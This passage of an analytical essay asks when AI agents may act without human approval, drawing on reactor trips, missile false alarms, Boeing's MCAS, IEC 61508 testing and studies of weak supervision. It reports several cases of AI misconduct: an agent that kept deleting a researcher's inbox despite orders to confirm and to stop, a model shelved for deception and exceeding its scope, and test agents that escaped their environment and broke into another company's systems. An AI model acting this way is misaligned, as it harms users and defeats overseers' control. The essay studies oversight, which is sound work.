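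The formula also requires a realistic estimate of L. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, doubt that organisations can sort their uses of AI into high and low stakes. In policing, their main example, a supervisor may rely on an AI summary of an incident report, seemingly a minor convenience, to decide whether a vulnerable person needs protection. They add that many minor uses together may change an organisation more than any single major one.

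This is a good objection to treating each step separately. If an agent makes the same $20 mistake with 50,000 customers, the loss is a million dollars, as large as the loss of the database. L should therefore cover the combined loss from all the actions that could go wrong together, including losses to people other than the owner. One careful review of the instruction behind the 50,000 messages would catch the shared mistake with far less work than approving each message.

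### How well people supervise agents

The best counterargument is that human supervision of agents is already poor, so a c of 0.5 may be too high. The safety driver in the Uber crash was supposedly supervising the car. If most owners click "approve" without reading, requiring their approval adds delay and very little safety.

Psychologists have for decades studied *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Inagaki also describes *complacency*, in which operators stop watching a system closely because it seems reliable. An agent that improves may therefore be supervised less carefully, since its owner sees fewer mistakes and has less reason to look for them.

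The habits of software developers, who have used agents more intensively than almost anyone, support this to some extent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Reviewing the code doesn't make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished program. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. The survey can't show why, but perhaps the heaviest users both hear about more incidents and have more requests to handle.

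The 61 percent figure is less worrying than it sounds because it includes developers who approve only one type of action without review, and that action could be as harmless as reading an ordinary file. By the formula above, skipping that review may be sensible. The figure is also self-reported and comes from a sample that doesn't represent developers in general.

Yan measured how 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked these seven actions 59.6 percent of the time. Most of them allowed one of the seven, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would find helpful. Without that action, the rate rises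 to about 68 percent.

So c was roughly 0.6 or 0.7, somewhat higher than in the table. But the test lasted only a few minutes, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. An owner who has seen hundreds of good requests in a row would probably pay less attention. On the other hand, Yan's participants had no real money or messages to lose, which may have made them more relaxed than they would be at home.

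People also seem to be poor judges of how well they supervise. Yan's participants felt equally in control under three approval systems, although one let through far more unwanted actions than the others. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them faster, when they had taken 19 percent longer.

Relins and Birks argue that there is a second problem besides attention. When a narrow system produces a risk score, an official can weigh it against facts the system didn't have. When general-purpose AI summarises a long case file, the official can't spot an important omission without reading the file, in which case the summary saves no time. In the formula, R approaches what it would take to do the whole job. Their argument is convincing for analysis and summaries, but less so for many actions. For example, an engineer can check which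 database an agent is about to delete without repeating the work that led to the request.

### What follows from weak supervision

Weak human supervision doesn't by itself justify autonomy, and it can be a reason to use agents less. Relins and Birks, for example, think human review of general-purpose AI is largely incoherent, and they conclude that police forces should pause operational use of the technology until there is better evidence. Anyone who wants to remove the human reviewer still has to show that the agent does well enough alone.

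If reviewers catch only 5 percent of mistakes instead of half, then by the formula, reviewing the routine step saves one cent and is hardly ever worthwhile. Reviewing the deletion still saves $500 on average, far more than the $20 for the engineer's time. Assuming the delay causes no losses, that review is worth the cost as long as the reviewer catches more than one in 500 wrong deletions. Poor supervision is therefore a good reason to drop many low-stakes approvals, but not high-stakes ones.

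A weak review can still be worse than none if people rely on it too much. A manager who believes someone checks every action may see no need for backups or limits on what the agent can access. Mistakes then become more common or do more damage, and the review catches too few to compensate.

Better supervision is the obvious alternative, but asking people fewer questions isn't enough to achieve it. In one version of Yan's experiment, an AI model let routine actions through and sent the rest to participants, including every out-of-bounds action. This cut requests from 18 to 10. Participants blocked 53.9 percent of the unwanted actions, a slightly smaller share than participants who reviewed every action.

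In another version, participants wrote their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. The system as a whole blocked only about 40 percent of unwanted actions. The few "never" rules worked every time without anyone having to pay attention.

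Developers seem to want something similar. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers called for firm limits, work that people can observe, or actions that people can reverse. Wu and colleagues also cite records from millions of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than beginners, but they also interrupted the agent more often. These users may have moved from approving each step to watching the work as a whole, which could be a better use of their attention.

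Watching an agent helps only if it acts slowly enough, or follows instructions reliably enough, for a person to interrupt it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and it didn't stop when she told it to.

### Deadlines that automation creates

Nobody needed those messages deleted within seconds. A reactor trip has a deadline set by the physics of the fuel, but the only time pressure in the inbox case came from how fast the agent worked. The owner of such an agent could make it pause before each batch of deletions and lose almost nothing. It is circular to let a machine run fast and then cite its speed as the reason nobody can supervise it.

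Competition makes the circle harder to leave. A trading firm's computers have to respond within a fraction of a second, largely because its rivals' computers do. A firm that made a person approve each trade would lose the business, so for that firm D is very high. But the companies whose shares it trades hardly benefit if prices adjust a few microseconds sooner. An exchange or regulator can slow all firms at once without putting any of them at a disadvantage, as circuit breakers do when they pause trading.

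Computer security has a similar race, and in 2026 AI made it much faster. That November, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that AI tools were finding new flaws in widely used software, and that organisations were racing to install fixes, known as patches, before attackers could exploit the flaws. According to a Google report they cite, criminals also use AI to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs. Publishing a patch therefore starts a race between attackers and everyone who hasn't installed it yet.

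Hurried patches can cause damage too. On 17 November, an internal network that the US National Security Agency uses for classified information went offline. The agency said this happened during routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on Fox News that after an alert about flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, patching had caused some systems to "not come back up".

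Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration also had outages that month, but the government and the companies reported no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by an attack. Microsoft said that AI had nothing to do with its outage, which it traced partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer. The NSA case is the clearest link between AI and a hurried repair, but the report doesn't suggest that an AI agent installed the patch unsupervised.

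Unlike the owner of the inbox, a company facing attackers can't remove the deadline, but the formula can still help it decide how long to wait. Suppose a patch has a 2 percent chance of causing a $500,000 outage, and an hour of testing catches half of such faults, saving $5,000 on average. If a break-in would cost $2 million, the hour's delay is worthwhile as long as the chance of a break-in during that hour is below 0.25 percent, ignoring the cost of the test itself. If an attack is already spreading, the company should probably install the patch at once. When a break-in is less likely, it should test first, and people have time to make that choice.

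Each company may be right to automate its defences, given what attackers are doing, but that doesn't settle whether society should accept the race. All the companies would be safer if it were slower. Researchers who find a flaw often tell the software's maker privately and give it time to prepare a fix before they publish. This gives defenders time that speed alone would not, though attackers may still find the same flaw.

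### Minutes for a human check

Few human decisions are as urgent as how to respond to a warning of nuclear attack. A land-based missile launched from the Soviet Union would have taken roughly half an hour to reach the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast would have taken much less. US warning computers raised serious false alarms in 1979 and 1980, and people had time to find the mistake in each case.

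On 9 November 1979, screens at several US command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations that would have detected real missiles, learned that they had detected none, and concluded within minutes that the alarm was false. The General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, later reported that test data had accidentally entered the live warning system.

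The false alarm that Mitchell and colleagues cite happened on 3 June 1980. A computer chip that cost less than a dollar had failed, putting stray 2s into messages that should have reported zero missiles. Accounts of the highest number on the screens range from 220 to 2,200. The numbers changed erratically, command centres had different totals, and the sensors again showed no attack. The same fault caused another false alarm three days later.

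The officers caught the error because they could compare the screen with separate sensors. An officer who could see only the faulty screen would have had the same few minutes but no good way to use them, much like Wiener's patient with ataxia. In the formula, c therefore depends on what a reviewer can check as well as on how long they have.

Waiting for confirmation was also risky, because in a real attack the United States might have lost many of the missiles in its silos. Some planners argued for launching them before the enemy's warheads arrived. But the country had other missiles on submarines at sea, which a first strike was unlikely to destroy, so a president who waited could still have retaliated.

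## Narrow scope and decisions made in advance

Engineers can take months to choose a reactor's trip limits because they do it before the plant starts up, whereas the officers who checked the missile warnings had only minutes to judge them. Many critics of the precedent argument see deciding in advance as the main difference between reflex protection and a general-purpose agent. They tend to use "narrow" and "pre-programmed" interchangeably to describe the accepted machines, but a machine can be either without being the other.

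A machine has *narrow scope* if it takes in few inputs and has few possible actions. It has *advance specification* if the people responsible for the result chose its trigger and response beforehand. For example, a bank's fraud filter has narrow scope if it receives only a dozen facts about each card payment, such as the amount, the country and the time since the last purchase, and can only approve or block the payment. But if the bank trained the filter on records of past fraud, it lacks advance specification, because nobody at the bank chose which combinations of facts would block a payment.

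The signalling at a large railway station has a broad scope, covering hundreds of signals, points and stretches of track, but engineers have written out in tables beforehand the conditions under which it may clear each route. An agent that takes on whatever its owner asks lacks both the narrow scope and the advance decisions that reactor trips have.

Narrow scope helps because a machine with two possible actions can go wrong in fewer ways, but it doesn't ensure that the machine acts for a good reason. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It got new pictures right, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow and the huskies didn't. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. An engineer writing the rule by hand would never have chosen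 snow, but might not have found a rule that worked, which is why people train such programs.

### A decision that people made earlier

Critics of the precedent argument often say that a person decided in advance when the reactor should shut down, and that the machine carries out that judgement without making its own.

Suppose a reactor trips when at least two of its four pressure channels read above a limit. Each channel is either above the limit or not, so there are 16 possible combinations. The reactor trips in 11 of them and keeps running in the other five. An engineer can list all 16 on one page, and a regulator can object to any of them. If the pressure rises ten years later, nobody has to decide what to do. Similarly, a bank customer who sets up a standing order in January has already decided on June's payment.

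Nobody decided to shut down this reactor on this particular night. The engineers decided about a class of situations, and if they had been in the control room, they might have noticed that two sensors had the same fault. The reactor would trip anyway. So the claim holds in the limited sense that people decided what the machine should do with each set of readings and accepted that the readings would sometimes be misleading.

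### Rules and standards

Lawyers draw a similar distinction between rules and standards. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) separates them by whether the law's content is decided before or after people act. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, because lawmakers decide in advance how fast drivers may go. Under a standard, such as a ban on "excessive" speed, drivers have to guess what is allowed, and a court decides afterwards whether they guessed correctly.

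Rules usually cost more to create than standards but less to apply, both for the people who must obey them and for the courts. Which is cheaper therefore depends on how often the situation arises. Suppose a rule costs $60,000 to work out and $1 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs nothing to write but takes $7 of somebody's time per case. The rule becomes cheaper after 10,000 cases.

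Most reactors trip far less often than that, so on cost alone a standard might look better. But no operator could work out in the seconds available what "keep the fuel safe" requires. Kaplow also argues that behaviour is more likely to match a rule than a standard when people can find out more easily what the rule requires. That point fits reactors better, because comparing a reading with a fixed number takes almost no time.

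The instruction "keep the service running" is a standard. If a company gives it to an agent that looks after its website and the disk fills up one night, the agent could keep the service running by deleting old activity logs, renting more storage on the company's card, switching off the nightly backup or shutting down a less important program. The company finds out in the morning which one the agent chose, and only then considers whether it was acceptable. The deleted logs, for example, might have been evidence in a lawsuit. If the agent has ten possible actions at each of eight steps, there are 100 million possible sequences, which is too many to list for a regulator.

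This doesn't make the agent unacceptable, because people often act under standards too. A doctor has to take reasonable care, and the company might give a night-shift engineer the same instruction about the website. But then the precedent for the agent is the engineer, and the reactor is barely relevant. Employers trust a night-shift engineer because of training, references and past work, and because an engineer who destroys evidence can lose a job or end up in court. Someone defending agents by analogy would probably do better to start with the engineer, and would need quite different evidence.

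A long list of instructions can make an agent look more like the reactor than it is. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) distinguishes how detailed a law is from when that detail is decided. A rule can be crude, such as one speed limit for every road, and a standard can be elaborate, such as a list of twenty factors for a judge to weigh. A company could likewise give its agent a fifty-page policy that leaves every difficult case to the agent's judgement. The most important decisions would still be made only when the agent acts.

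### Tracing an action back to a person

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed two necessary conditions for people to remain in control of a machine that acts by itself. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons for acting and to the facts that bear on them, which the wolf program failed to do. The *tracing* condition concerns the people who design and use the machine.

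We hold drunk drivers responsible for a crash even if they were incapable of driving safely at the time, because they chose to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to machines with many makers and users. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably blame them for those effects.

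Advance specification requires more than a responsible human. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person can't blame the coin for the result, but didn't choose heads either. An agent's owner could likewise be fully responsible for an action that no person decided on. Showing that a human is responsible for an agent's action therefore doesn't show that a human decided on it earlier, as someone did for a reactor trip.

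In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) come close to making the stronger claim about agents. They argue that whenever a system appears to decide something, it is really applying objectives, constraints and options that people chose. If an agent deletes a company's live systems, people set its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. They want to stop companies from using the word "autonomous" to avoid blame, and their argument works well for that purpose.

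Giving someone permission to do something is different from deciding that they should do it. A defender of agents could argue that an agent, like a reactor's protection system, only executes decisions people have already made, but this overlooks that difference. A museum director who gives a guard the keys has not decided that the guard should take the paintings home. The director may deserve some of the blame if that happens, but nobody responsible for the museum considered and approved the removal beforehand.

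### How much of an agent's behaviour people have specified

A better reply is that reactor protection systems and AI agents are both specified in advance to some degree, though neither is specified completely. Reactor designers didn't foresee every accident. For agents, owners grant or refuse permissions, companies write policies, and developers train models to refuse certain requests and to check back before risky steps.

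Permissions that software enforces are decisions made in advance. If the owner withholds access to a bank account, the agent can't spend from it, whatever it concludes. But a permission only limits which actions the agent can take, and doesn't specify what should trigger them. An owner who lets an agent delete files still hasn't decided when it should delete them.

With a written policy, the model also has to interpret the words. If the policy says "Never delete customer records" and the agent finds two entries for one customer, it has to decide whether the duplicate counts as a record. And unless separate software enforces the policy, the agent may not follow it, as happened when an agent deleted the safety researcher's email.

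Training leaves even less to inspect. Developers reward a model for behaving well in many examples and hope that it will behave similarly elsewhere. This produces a tendency that they can measure but can't look up in a document, as an engineer can look up a trip limit.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra show how such a tendency can change. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it in September. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) reported that it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model showed high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what it had been asked to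 do without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on keeping to its authorised scope and the other on reporting its actions.

A newer model can be worse at keeping to its task, so an owner who trusts one version can't assume the next is as trustworthy. Replacing a reactor's sensors could also introduce a fault, but the engineers can at least check that the limit is still the number they approved. Poor reporting matters too, because an owner often has to rely on the agent's own account to judge its work afterwards.

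This case is limited evidence, because a model that does worse than its predecessor may still keep to its task most of the time, and later models may do better. OpenAI also found the problem and held the model back, as a developer should. But agents have gone outside their limits in practice as well as in scored tests. Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026) recount in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* that in July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI left their test environment and broke into another company's systems.

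Even a perfectly obedient agent would sometimes have to guess where its task ended, as with the unrequested call to the airport in Yan's experiment. Other cases are so odd that a policy probably wouldn't mention them. When Claude ran Anthropic's office shop in 2025, its instructions were to stock things employees wanted, set prices, manage the inventory and make a profit. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how it offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When someone told it it was a computer program, it tried to contact the company's security team.

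Some of an agent's actions are specified in advance more fully than others, so it makes more sense to ask whether autonomy is justified for a particular action than for the agent as a whole. Suppose a shop's managers decide that every customer whose parcel is ten days late should get a refund, up to $20, and software checks the date and the amount before any money moves. A language model may write the accompanying message, but people have already set both the trigger and the payment. In that respect, the refund is much like a reactor trip. If the same agent then decides to placate an angry customer with a free television, the refund rule doesn't justify that decision.

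### A specified machine that failed

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had a narrow task that Boeing specified in advance, yet it contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some steep manoeuvres. To correct for this, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the angle between the wing and the oncoming air exceeded a set limit. It was a handling aid rather than an emergency device, but it acted without asking the pilots.

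The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report on Lion Air Flight 610 that one sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high. After take-off on 29 October 2018, MCAS began to push the nose down in response to a danger that didn't exist. The captain used the switches on the control column to bring it back up. But MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released the switches, and it did so more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

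In a reactor, voting between channels protects against one bad sensor. Boeing's engineers instead relied on the pilots to notice and correct unwanted movements within seconds. In 2020 the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and described the result as catastrophic.

The Lion Air pilots had even less chance, because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual. During development, Boeing had extended MCAS to lower speeds, removed a second condition for starting it and raised the most it could move the tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. In 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not been adequately aware of what MCAS did. When Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed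 in March 2019, again after a false sensor reading, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS but had not yet changed the software.

Boeing had chosen the trigger and the response, so in that sense it had decided on each of those movements in advance. But it had not properly worked through what its rule would do when a sensor was broken and the crew was confused. Specifying a rule in advance is worth much less when the people who write it don't understand all its consequences.

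The repaired MCAS software, which the FAA approved in November 2020, compares both sensors and leaves MCAS off if they disagree too much. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can't push the nose down so far that the pilots are unable to pull it up again. These changes, together with better information for pilots, made MCAS acceptable. Its scope is still narrow and people still specify its trigger and response in advance, but this was also true of the original version, so these two properties can't be enough by themselves. Advance specification did make the repair easier, because investigators could identify the faulty rule and engineers could rewrite it.

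### Who answers for an action that nobody specified

A few months before the first crash, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven described how responsibility can be lost when several people each do part of a job. In their example, the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the important decisions will be made by military commanders, who accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility that the tracing condition requires. MCAS was close to this case because its designers relied on pilots who didn't know it was there.

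Investigators could at least find out who had made which decisions about MCAS. US prosecutors charged Boeing with fraud over what two employees had told the FAA about the system, and in 2021 the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation. Individuals were harder to hold responsible, and a jury acquitted the only employee who stood trial. If a general-purpose agent causes harm, there may be no faulty rule for investigators to find.

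Deleting the logs to keep the website running could ruin another company's lawsuit. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability for AI agents, explains that under negligence law the injured company would have to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. The website's owner could have written a clearer instruction, but the developer could also have built an agent that handles vague instructions better. Other companies may have supplied the training data, the software around the model or a second agent that did part of the work. Lawyers call this difficulty in assigning responsibility the problem of many hands. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the EU AI Act's requirements for providers to disclose information to one another don't solve it for agents.

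Negligence depends on whether a reasonable person could have anticipated the type of harm. This weakens a developer's defence that nobody could have predicted the deletion, because anyone can predict that an agent with permission to delete files will sometimes delete the wrong one, even if nobody can predict which file it will be.

Interface proposes that liability should follow control, as in British law on self-driving cars. While such a car drives itself, the person inside is not liable for how it drives. Insurers compensate victims quickly and can then recover the money from the manufacturer or software developer. For agents, Interface suggests five levels of autonomy. Users would bear most of the liability at the lowest two, and developers would bear more as the agent takes over decisions.

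A British self-driving car needs official authorisation before it can drive itself, and a particular company must take responsibility for how it drives, but an agent's owner can raise its autonomy in a settings menu without approval. It would then seem unfair to move all liability to the developer if the owner ignored a clear warning, or to leave it all with the owner if the warning was one of dozens.

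Strict liability, under which someone must pay even if they took reasonable care, would avoid much of this argument. It would compensate the injured company, but it wouldn't mean that anyone had considered the deletion beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent the harm, not just someone to blame.

Having to pay for mistakes may provide some of that motivation. After one expensive deletion, the developer or the website's owner is likely to write a rule that no agent may delete logs less than a year old, and to have software enforce it. Courts often make a vague standard more definite in the same way, one case at a time. But somebody has to suffer the first mistake of each kind, and an agent that keeps taking on new tasks will keep making new kinds of mistakes.

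## Verification: what counts as proof that a machine may act alone

Engineers who build reflex protection have to estimate how often a device will fail before it is used, and show their evidence to someone who can reject it. A company that writes a new rule after each expensive mistake learns how reliable its agent is from the damage. Many protection engineers start from IEC 61508, a standard that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) completed in 2000 and revised in 2010. It applies to safety systems with electrical, electronic or programmable parts, and several industries, including chemicals, railways and cars, have adapted it.

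### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 has four *safety integrity levels*, and level 4 is the strictest. If a protective function has to act no more than once a year, as many emergency shutdowns do, its level depends on its probability of failure on demand. If it has to act more often, or all the time, its level depends on its hourly rate of dangerous failures.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous use |
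|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Designers work out the safety integrity level they need from the hazard. The European Spallation Source (ESS), a research centre in Sweden, did this for a high-voltage area where a protective device shuts off the power if someone opens the gate. ESS's *IEC61508 Overall Safety Requirements and their Allocation Document for PSS0* (2018) sets a target of at most one chance in a million per year that an electric shock kills an employee. It divides this target by the expected frequency of such deaths without the device to find how often the device may fail when needed. For example, if there would otherwise be one death in 5,000 years, the device may fail at most 0.5% of the times it is needed, which corresponds to level 2.

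An agent's owner could do the same calculation, but would first have to list the harms the agent might cause, estimate how often each would happen without safeguards, and decide what rate is tolerable. It's hard to see how anyone could list every harm for an agent that takes on any task.

To qualify for a level, a system needs more than a low failure probability. The standard also sets minimum redundancy and recommends methods for avoiding design mistakes, because the probability calculation covers only parts that break at random.

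### Faults that stay hidden

Suppose a relay has two undetected dangerous failures per million hours. "Undetected" means that nothing reveals the fault until someone tests the relay or a real demand arrives. If engineers test it once a year, or every 8,760 hours, a fault will on average appear halfway through the year and stay hidden for the other half. The average probability of failure on demand is therefore

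0.000002 × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0088

This is within level 2. If the same relay is tested every two years, the interval that ESS assumes for its own devices, its probability rises to about 0.018 and it drops to level 1. Monthly testing would lower the probability to about 0.0007, low enough for level 3, without any change in how well the relay is made.

Periodic tests matter so much for protective devices because these devices sit idle nearly all the time, and an idle device that has failed looks the same as one that works. An agent works all day, so people discover many of its faults quickly. This makes its reliability easier to measure, but only for mistakes that somebody notices. An agent that leaves an important email out of every summary may go on doing so for months.

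One cause can disable two relays at once, just as it can disable several of a reactor's channels. ESS assumes that such shared causes account for 10 percent of failures in redundant sensors and switches. The chance that both relays have failed is then at least 0.1 × 0.0088, or about nine in 10,000, compared with roughly one in 10,000 if they failed independently.

### Three thousand tests without a failure

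Engineers can look up a relay's failure rate in records of thousands of similar relays. Software has no such rate because it doesn't wear out. Butler and Finelli pointed out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that software faults are there from the start and cause errors only on particular inputs. Engineers have to run the software on many inputs to find out how often that happens.

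Suppose a shutdown program fails, on average, once in 1,000 demands. Its chance of passing *n* independent tests is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent at about 3,000 tests. So if a program passes 3,000 tests, engineers can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. After *n* tests without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/*n*. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and engineers need about 4,700 tests in total for the same claim.

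The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2009), which reprints part of the 2000 edition of IEC 61508, uses the same formula. For 95 percent confidence, the standard requires 300 failure-free demands for level 1, 3,000 for level 2, 30,000 for level 3 and 300,000 for level 4. These numbers are high enough to meet the strict end of each level's band.

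The rule holds only if the tests have the same mix of situations as real use, each run is independent of the others, and the testers have an adequate way to detect failures. Experience in service can also count if the software version is identical, people use it in a similar way, and someone reliably records its failures. A company that replaces the model inside its agent every few months would have to start counting again each time.

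A reactor trip meets these conditions fairly well because it has few inputs. In the standard's example, a shutdown depends on two variables, and checking its thresholds to within 1 percent of each variable's range takes about 10,000 evenly spread tests. By the same reasoning, a third variable would raise the number to a million. An agent that reads email has no short list of variables to spread the tests over, and a single unusual sentence can change what it does.

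### Reliability too high to test

Even for conventional software, testing can't support the most demanding reliability claims. Butler and Finelli of NASA considered an aircraft computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. It would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Even if engineers tested 10,000 units at once, they would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

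The demonstration takes so long because a flight-control computer handles about ten new inputs every second and could fail on any of them. If a system received only one input a month, and engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second, the same demonstration would take 16 days. This makes emergency shutdown systems, which rarely have to act, easier to verify than machines that make decisions all day.

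*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that if a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, an observer with no other evidence should give it only even odds of running another 1,000 without failing. Anyone who expects a million hours must have had good reasons to expect something like that before the test. Such reasons might include a simple design or small changes to a predecessor that has worked well for years, but Littlewood and Strigini thought that these could support only modest claims about complex software.

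They also doubted that redundancy could fill the gap. In experiments, separate teams wrote programs for the same job, and the programs tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. Companies that use one AI model to check another will probably have a similar problem. If both models tend to misread the same ambiguous requests, the checker will catch fewer mistakes than its average score suggests.

However, an agent that files invoices does not need a failure rate as low as one in a billion. A developer can also run thousands of copies of an agent at once, so 3,000 tests may take less than a day. For ordinary work, the main difficulties are finding tests that resemble the real tasks and noticing every failure.

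### Errors over a long task

A test of an agent may involve hundreds of steps. Suppose an agent makes an error in 0.1 percent of its steps, errors are independent and nobody corrects them. Its chance of completing 500 steps without an error is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 percent. To fail only one such task in 1,000, it could make no more than about one error in 500,000 steps.

If the agent notices and repairs half of its errors before they do harm, its chance of success rises to 78 percent. If it repairs nine in ten, the chance rises to 95 percent. But *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, concludes that most current designs have limited ability to detect and undo a mistake deep into a long task. An early mistake can then affect every later step.

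Counting steps can also be misleading. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run with 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent. An error in one of the other 96 would have mattered only if it affected those two. Errors can add steps too, since repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80.

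Errors are also not independent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the Berkeley research group METR, reports results for GPT-5, a model from 2025, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest. An owner could learn from such results which tasks to withhold, but running the agent 3,000 times on tasks it happens to be good at would reveal almost nothing about the others.

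### What recent studies of agents found

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, used ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to measure more than an agent's average success rate. They tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and calculated twelve scores. These cover whether an agent behaves the same way each time, copes with faults and rephrased instructions, predicts when it is likely to fail, and avoids failures that do serious harm.

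Their score for consistent outcomes shows why an average success rate isn't enough. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, its score for that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds half the time at every task scores 0. An agent that always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails at the other half scores 1, although both have a success rate of 50 percent. An owner could safely let the second agent work unsupervised on the tasks it always succeeds at, but would have to supervise the first on every task.

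Rabanser and colleagues found that across models released over 24 months, reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose much more. Part of this gap may reflect what they chose to measure. An agent scores lower if its route to the right answer, or the cost of getting there, varies between runs, though they acknowledge that varied routes can be desirable in open-ended work. An owner who only wants the right refund to go out may not care about this variation, but a regulator would care more, because an agent that varies its route is harder to audit.

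The safety score was left out of the overall total because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 percent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes this pattern as common among agents, whose failures are mostly harmless but occasionally disastrous. It recommends measuring everything an agent does during a task as well as the final result.

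Long inputs are a separate problem. In *Staying on Task* (2026), models worked through inputs made up of many small exercises, such as sorting lists of identifiers. The best model, from the company DeepSeek, got 91 percent right when the input was about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) long and 55 percent at 128,000. The models often lost their place and correctly sorted the wrong list. These exercises are artificial, and an agent that could write a short sorting program would avoid much of the difficulty. But an agent also has to keep its place in a long record of its own work.

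*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that the risk of failure at each step rises as a task goes on, so a constant rate of 0.1 percent would be too optimistic for the later steps. It reports an average reliability of 61 percent per step and projects success rates of 42 percent over eight steps and 24 percent over 100. At that average reliability, an agent would complete eight steps only about 2 percent of the time. The projected rates therefore can't describe a typical agent, though a mixture of very reliable and very unreliable agents could produce them.

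Company tests show faster progress on at least one kind of failure. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, went beyond the target 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of trials. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent after 100 trials without a failure, or 0.1 percent after 3,000.

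### Longer tasks, and tests that models cheat

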